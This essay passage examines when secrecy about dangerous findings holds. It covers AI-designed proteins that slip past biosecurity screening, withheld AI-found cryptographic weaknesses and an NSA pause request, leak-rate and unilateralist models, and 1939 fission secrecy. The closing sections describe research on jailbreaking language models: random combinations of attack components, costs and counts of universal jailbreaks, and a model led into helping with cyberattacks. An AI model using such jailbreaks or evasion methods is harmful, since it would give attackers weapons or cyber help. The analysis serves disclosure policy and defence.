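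Other scientists would normally expect to download the sequences and code, but Wittmann and colleagues gave both to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers, from low-risk summaries up to the software that generated the variants. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. Biosecurity experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy.

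With this arrangement, a developer of screening software could get the sequences to test its product without getting the code to design more. The decision also doesn't rest with Microsoft, which might be tempted to refuse a critic or a competitor. The researchers' plan also lets IBBIS release material once it is no longer dangerous, and lets another organisation take over the archive if IBBIS closes. FAR.AI's disclosure statement has no such provisions.

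IBBIS isn't a complete outsider, though, because one of the paper's authors works there and it develops its own free screening tool. A scientist who thought the paper exaggerated the danger would have to ask an organisation connected with the paper for the data to prove it.

Anyone could also learn from the published paper that free AI tools could disguise a dangerous protein from the screening software. A skilled attacker could try to repeat the work without asking IBBIS for anything. By publication the developers had a patch, but it missed about 3% of the likeliest variants, and the restricted files could help someone identify those.

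### What Anthropic published about cryptography

In cryptography, researchers normally publish attacks on one another's systems, because people trust systems that have withstood such attacks. Anthropic followed that custom at first. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes two attacks Anthropic's researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish both without immediately endangering anyone.

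On 30 November 2026 it published new results that were closer to systems people rely on. They were about lattice cryptography, which is based on hard problems involving regular grids of points in many dimensions. This is a leading kind of post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and the American standards agency NIST has based several of its post-quantum standards on it.

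Anthropic showed the results to outsiders before publishing them. Several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) received them on 16 November, and CIRG published its verdict on the same day as the papers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the main result is a new quantum attack on certain lattices with a regular structure. As the mathematical objects in such a system get bigger, the computation needed for the attack grows much more slowly than cryptographers had believed possible.

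The attack does not come close to breaking NIST's current standards. Stronger versions of the standards use more components, each of a fixed size, so the attack never gets the large components it needs to have an advantage. It would take far more than 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer, which is vastly more than the best earlier attacks require. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, likewise reported that the work only slightly weakened the mathematics behind two standards.

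CIRG's members had two weeks to study the papers before the public saw them, so the first headlines could include an expert opinion from outside the company. Anthropic chose the reviewers, but they did more than reassure people. They expected others to improve the attack soon and advised users to choose the highest level of security their systems could support. They also asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted attack and how much effort each attempt had taken, information the companies might prefer to keep private.

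### What Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

Two days later, the public learned of other findings. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) quotes two American government notices of 2 December. Three federal bodies announced in one that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government systems, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" in the other.

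*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price. The warnings could both be true, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but readers couldn't tell how worried to be without knowing what the companies had found.

Anthropic and OpenAI tried to calm people on 5 December with a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. Each company's researchers, working independently, had come across weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security depends on while they were testing unreleased models. These weaknesses come from the mathematics behind the methods, so they were there from the beginning. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, have nothing to do with the lattice papers, and pose no immediate threat to the public.

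The statement does not name an algorithm. The companies promptly told the US government about the findings and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also strengthening their models' safeguards so that customers can't use the models to develop similar attacks.

VandeHei (2026) adds in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. He reports that they and the government had been discussing this privately since the summer. If so, at least three companies and two government agencies kept the secret for months.

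### The NSA's request

The government apparently wanted the research itself to stop, at least for a while. In a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two anonymous sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. VandeHei also reports the request but is unsure whether all the companies complied. The joint statement doesn't announce a pause.

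According to the same Reuters sources, the NSA is considering much broader rules. People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

A pause can prevent theft that secrecy can't, because no one can steal a discovery before it is made. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

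Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, considers responsible disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use and people need time to respond (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). But she opposes a pause, because she thinks cryptography is strong as a result of researchers openly attacking it for decades. She argues that a pause would slow the defenders without stopping their adversaries, since no one can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a handful of companies.

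Goldwasser has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as her article discloses. Her argument still has some support, since two of the companies found weaknesses separately within months, and a third company elsewhere could presumably do the same. The statement doesn't make clear whether the two found the *same* weaknesses, which would be stronger evidence. One of the Reuters sources pointed out that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

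A clearance rule would also make access depend partly on nationality. AI companies employ experts from all over the world, and would have to seek exemptions for the foreign ones or give the work to Americans. The government could even classify some foreign cryptographers' own research and forbid them to read it.

The NSA has its own interest in these weaknesses because it breaks codes. If it saw every weakness first, it could exploit some before anyone else heard about them. There is no sign that it did so here. It publicly urged people to move to encryption that doesn't have these weaknesses, which would make the weaknesses useless for spying. But under a first-look rule, outsiders would learn of a weakness only if the NSA decided to warn them.

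### Checking a claim without seeing the method

Magicians prove they have a method by performing the effect, and some mathematicians have done the same. In 1535 Niccolò Tartaglia won a public contest in Venice by solving thirty problems on cubic equations that a rival had set him, and he kept his general method to himself.

A complete attack on a cryptographic system allows a similar test. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that the attack on HAWK is extremely easy to check, because it takes only a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. Anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A company that wanted to keep its code secret could demonstrate the attack by decrypting messages that outsiders had encrypted.

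The attack on AES is harder to check because it only makes an existing kind of attack faster. A computer can verify a formal proof of the speed-up, but a human expert still has to read the theorem to make sure it means what the company claims, and the theorem may reveal the weakness.

The findings that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding may be of this second kind. If the companies have not cracked any encryption, they have no decrypted messages to show. They could still have published a commitment to their findings, as Anthropic does for software flaws, but their joint statement does not include one. The hash function needed for a commitment would probably have been safe to use, because the companies say their findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, one of which relies on hash functions.

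A commitment would have let historians later check what each company knew in December 2026, but it would not have helped a bank decide that week whether to replace its encryption. For that decision, the bank had to trust two companies and a government whose notices seemed to conflict. A panel like CIRG could help if its members were allowed to see the findings and publish their own opinion of the danger, though each additional reader might leak the findings.

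### What an announcement gives away

Even a short announcement tells rivals that there is something to find. Let C be the cost of a search, V the value of success and *p* the chance of succeeding. The search is worth making when

*p* × V > C

Suppose a foreign intelligence service could spend $20 million looking for a weakness worth $100 million to it. If it thinks the chance of success is 5%, the search is worth only $5 million on average, so it doesn't start. Then two American companies announce that such weaknesses exist and that AI models found them. The service raises its estimate to 40%, which makes the search worth $40 million, and it starts looking. These numbers are invented, but the service could change its mind this way without learning anything about the method.

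The joint statement also narrows a rival's search. It places the weaknesses in the mathematics rather than in programming mistakes, and it recommends post-quantum cryptography because that rests on different mathematics. Post-quantum standards mainly replace older methods based on factoring large numbers or on elliptic curves, so a rival would probably start with those.

The decision to withhold exact dates makes more sense given that rivals who knew a model had found a weakness in a weekend would expect the search to take little effort. CIRG's request for details of the companies' efforts is awkward for the same reason. Publishing how much effort went into a long attack gives users more reason to trust a system that survived it, but if the system fell, attackers can use the same information to estimate how much effort they need.

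Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". If he is right, rivals would have found the weaknesses eventually, and the announcement mostly affects how soon. The warning was also something people could act on. A bank can begin replacing its encryption without knowing what is wrong with the old kind, whereas a jailbreak victim can't install a better safeguard on someone else's model. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what they found, don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027.

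## When does secrecy among peers hold, and when does it fail?

A secret can get out because someone who knows it tells, as the Masked Magician did, or because someone else works it out independently. Expulsion, NDAs and security clearances affect only the people who already know, so they protect a secret much better when outsiders are unlikely to discover it themselves.

### How long a secret lasts

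A simple model shows how large the difference can be. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose *n* people know a secret, each of them leaks it at a rate of *m* a year, and outsiders rediscover it at a rate of *r* a year. On average, the secret lasts

1 / (*nm* + *r*) years

In a circle of 200 people, each with about a one in 1,000 chance of leaking in any year, someone leaks about once every five years (*nm* = 0.2). If outsiders would find the secret about once in twenty years (*r* = 0.05), the secret lasts four years on average. Halving the circle to 100 people adds about 2.7 years.

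Now suppose outsiders would find the secret four times a year (*r* = 4). It lasts about 87 days, and halving the circle adds about two. Even if no insider ever leaked, the secret would last only 91 days.

A magic society's exams and sponsors limit how many people know a secret, and the threat of expulsion makes each of them less likely to reveal it. Neither affects how often outsiders discover it on their own. Peer norms can therefore keep a secret hidden for years longer if outsiders rarely discover it, but add hardly any time if they discover it every few months.

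Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a similar model to calculate how long a conspiracy could stay hidden. He estimated leak rates from three scandals that insiders had exposed. The lowest rate, about four in a million per person per year, came from the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme. The highest, about one in 4,000, came from the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. With the FBI rate in the model, the first secret would last ten years instead of four, but the second would last 90 days instead of 87.

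Grimes deliberately overcounted the insiders, including all 30,000 NSA staff for PRISM, so the true leak rates were probably higher than he estimated. But he could study only secrets that came out, which pushes his estimates up. He also left out discovery by outsiders, which matters most when anyone with a computer can look for the same jailbreak.

The model assumes that both rates stay constant, that people act independently and that a single leak ends the secret. Each assumption can fail. A new AI model can raise *r* overnight. One leak may encourage another, or may reach a single foreign government without the public finding out. Secrets also vary widely around the average. If their average life is four years, half would be out within 2.8 years.

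Insiders' behaviour also depends on how other people treat them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that dissatisfied researchers may publish a flaw in retaliation or to force a quick fix, and cite an independent researcher who recently made six Microsoft flaws public. A company that imposes a harsh NDA could therefore cause more leaks.

Shrinking the circle can backfire too, because the people left out may start looking for the secret themselves. If each of the 100 people shut out in the first example had a one in 1,000 chance per year of working out the secret and revealing it, the smaller circle would keep it no longer than the larger one.

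### Twenty well-meaning people

Some people reveal a secret because they believe it is the right thing to do. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this happens too often even when everyone wants to help. Each person estimates how much good or harm publication would do, and some estimates are too optimistic. If anyone can publish alone, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group.

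Suppose twenty researchers know of a jailbreak that would do more harm than good if published, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 ≈ 64%

With ten researchers it would be 40%. Choosing only people of good character would not solve this, since all twenty already mean well. Threatening expulsion may not help much either, because someone who thinks she is saving lives may accept it.

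Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. For example, the twenty researchers could vote, with a majority needed to publish. If their mistakes were independent, the chance of eleven or more making the same one would be about one in two billion. But twenty colleagues who had read the same misleading test report could easily all be wrong.

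A researcher who can't contact the others could imagine how they would vote, or set herself a higher standard. In one version of the model with four people, each should act only if the benefit looks larger than the typical error in such estimates. It is also unclear who should get a vote. Bostrom and colleagues suggest there may be a moral case for including everyone the decision affects. For a jailbreak, that could include patients at a hospital an attacker might target.

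They concede that history does not clearly support their view. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, discusses this concession.

I think Ellsberg's example supports revealing that a company ignored a jailbreak report more than it supports publishing the jailbreak. Voters could use the Pentagon Papers to judge their government. Customers and regulators could similarly judge a company if they knew it had ignored a warning, but they would have little use for the prompt.

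The curse also applies to outsiders, because anyone who rediscovers a secret can decide to publish it. In the late 1970s only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept quiet. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, had made no promise to any of them. They pieced together the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

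### The physicists who stopped publishing

In 1939 a few physicists tried to create a rule of secrecy among colleagues who were used to publishing everything. They had just learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each split released enough new neutrons, they could split more nuclei in a chain reaction and possibly cause an enormous explosion.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), he wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie on 2 February that physicists might have to stop publishing on fission, and that he would send a cable if they agreed to do so. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot-Curie about fission but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March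 the French team published its discovery that fission releases neutrons.

Fermi's and Szilard's groups at Columbia had found the same thing that month. Fermi hated the idea of secrecy, but when Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, outvoted him, he agreed to delay publication. At the end of March their allies sent Joliot-Curie a proposal. Physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record who had been first but delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately.

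Leading British physicists agreed, as did a rival group in Washington. Joliot-Curie cabled back, "MY OPINION IS TO PUBLISH NOW". He believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, his team might lose the credit and the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He also expected private copies to reach Germany.

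The French believed scientists everywhere were working on the problem. In fact, Weart writes, only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment, and it was willing to wait. Joliot-Curie may have given up on secrecy partly because he overestimated *r*. His team's next paper, in April, estimated how many neutrons each fission released. It prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and official research programmes followed.

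A second attempt worked. In June 1940, as France was falling, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists. The committee let harmless papers through and withheld the rest, with no government involvement. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. In 1946, *Physical Review* printed the papers it had held back (APS News, 2024).

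Breit had two advantages that Szilard had lacked in 1939. The war had made the danger obvious, and Breit chaired a subcommittee at the National Academy of Sciences, while Szilard had no job. Both men could work through a few journal editors. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through the office of John Tate, the editor of *Physical Review*, who joined both men's schemes. Today, anyone with an account on X can publish a jailbreak without going through an editor.

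The most valuable secret may have been a measurement by Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a nuclear reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but he agreed when George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked. German scientists also measured carbon, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. The Americans' silence mattered because publishing their result might have corrected the Germans' mistake.

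*Nuclear Fission* (1986) describes the general idea of an atomic bomb as common knowledge in 1939, so physicists could hide only the details. The lack of publications was itself a clue to their work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched the journals and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years. He concluded that they were working on a bomb. Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) calls his reasoning "almost Holmesian". Flyorov then wrote to Stalin.

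The silence was fairly easy to notice. During the war, TIME reported that American scientific publications had adopted "voluntary censorship" and that *Physical Review* had so little to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one.

Linda Hall Library credits Flyorov's letter with starting the Soviet bomb project. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) gives more weight to spies, who had been sending reports on foreign bomb research since autumn 1941. The government ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942. Flyorov's inference was probably one reason among several, but it shows that keeping a secret can raise *r*. If the AI companies that had been publishing attacks on cryptography suddenly stopped, a foreign agency could draw a similar conclusion.

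### Why software's rules may not suit AI

The physicists had little reason to publish for the sake of defence. Shevlane and Dafoe point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. A report of a software flaw, by contrast, helps the vendor fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers had borrowed computer security's case for openness without checking whether their own field was similar.

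They were responding to an argument that began in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the largest versions of GPT-2, a model that writes text, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. The company called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that holding GPT-2 back was futile. One of them pointed out that embargoes on software flaws often last about a month, while OpenAI had waited several months.

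Shevlane and Dafoe identify two main factors that determine how much a publication helps attackers. The first is counterfactual possession, meaning whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by finding it themselves or from one another. The second is whether they could understand and apply it. Both factors also affect how much it helps defenders, along with three others:

- how many more people would work on a solution
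- whether an effective solution exists
- how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it

Software flaws usually do well on this test. Within weeks, a vendor can often write a patch that removes the flaw, and many computers install it automatically. AI misuse can be harder to stop because it often exploits ordinary human habits. In one case, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. No patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Software that detects fakes may help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it.

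Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They did not weigh the other benefits of open research, such as faster scientific progress, so their conclusion is not a complete case for secrecy.

Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to give the most help to attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a method but not to discover it. AI agents could change who is in that zone. An agent can help a less skilled person use a published method, which makes publishing more dangerous. It can also help someone discover an unpublished method, which makes secrecy less useful. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework predates capable agents and doesn't settle which effect is larger.

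They also reject the excuse that another research group will soon publish the same thing. They say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Joliot-Curie's fear of losing the race to publish is an example of the reasoning they reject. If every laboratory reasons that way, one of them will publish the result even if all of them would have preferred to wait.

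Shevlane and Dafoe's argument applies less well to jailbreaks that a company can block on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Jailbreaks of open-weight models are more like their example of a flaw that is expensive to fix, the master-key weakness that Matt Blaze published.

### Four kinds of secret

The table compares typical cases, and there are exceptions in every cell.

| | Magic trick | Software flaw | Jailbreak | Dangerous capability finding |
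|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do likely exposers value membership? | Magicians do; television companies and spectators don't | Many professional researchers do; criminals don't | Some want access to bounties; others gain followers by publishing | Employees value their jobs; rival laboratories owe the finder nothing |
| How hard do outsiders search? | Most don't; a few fans study recordings | Very hard, increasingly with AI | Hard, often from the day a model is released | A few rivals and governments search with large budgets |
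| Is skill needed beyond the secret? | Usually, and often years of practice | Little if someone publishes a working attack | Little to use the prompt; sometimes a lot to act on the answer | Often a lot, plus computing power |
| How bad is a leak? | Lost income and enjoyment | From trivial to a hospital shutdown | From trivial to help with a weapon of mass destruction | Potentially as bad or worse, and hard to reverse |
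| Can the flaw be fixed? | The performer can change the method, at a cost | Usually, but users may install the patch late | Often on a company's servers; not in downloaded copies | Sometimes people can replace the vulnerable system, but this may take years |

The first row shows the biggest problem with applying the magicians' rule to jailbreaks. A magician who exposes a trick loses standing among the peers whose opinion she cares about, while a jailbreaker like Pliny the Liberator gains standing by announcing a jailbreak of a new model. If a jailbreaker's peers admire exposure, their approval rewards behaviour that a magic society would punish.

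Employees who learn of a dangerous capability are more like members of a magic society because they are easier to identify, have careers to lose, and depend on colleagues for access to new work. Secrecy among them may hold quite well, but it can't bind a laboratory in another country that is running the same search. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, each found weaknesses in cryptography independently.

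The people likely to use a leaked jailbreak are also more dangerous than those likely to use a leaked card trick. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks, and that some former members of Boko Haram said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. When a leak could do that much harm, even delaying it briefly may be worthwhile if someone uses the time to fix the model.

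### Finding a jailbreak again

Two strangers will rarely write exactly the same jailbreak. Timm and colleagues built theirs from 67 simple components, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. But an attacker doesn't need a particular jailbreak if another will do the same job, so for jailbreaks, *r* should measure how often outsiders find any equivalent one.

By that measure, *r* can be very high. If the random combinations that Timm and colleagues tried on Grok 4.5 were typical, the model had millions of universal jailbreaks, many of them nearly identical. Finding one cost $58 on average. If one new attacker a month spent that much, *r* would be 12, and a circle of 200 people could keep the secret for about a month, while a circle of 100 could keep it six hours longer.

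Different searches also tended to succeed in the same places. Timm and colleagues compared random combinations with expert-designed ones across two vulnerable models and five areas of harm, and found a correlation of 0.93 between their success rates. The expert found many more jailbreaks, but mostly by exploiting weaknesses that the random search had already exposed. A researcher who finds a weakness in a vulnerable model should assume that other people can find it too.

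The same search found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so a secret about either model should last longer. It is hard to say how much longer, because finding none in 1,000 random attempts is still consistent with a rate of about three in 1,000, and Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's answers. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

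An AI agent can make that kind of adjustment, so it should do better than a random search. But nobody appears to have published a figure for how often agents rediscover privately reported jailbreaks. Before fixing the reported weaknesses in a model, a developer could measure this by giving agents a fixed budget to attack it and counting how many of those weaknesses they find. Agents have found the same software flaws within days of one another, which is a reason to expect a high number, at least for poorly protected models.

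A developer can lower *r* by improving its safeguards, which the people keeping the secret cannot do. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3, and none were on its successor, Grok 4.5. But in the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3.
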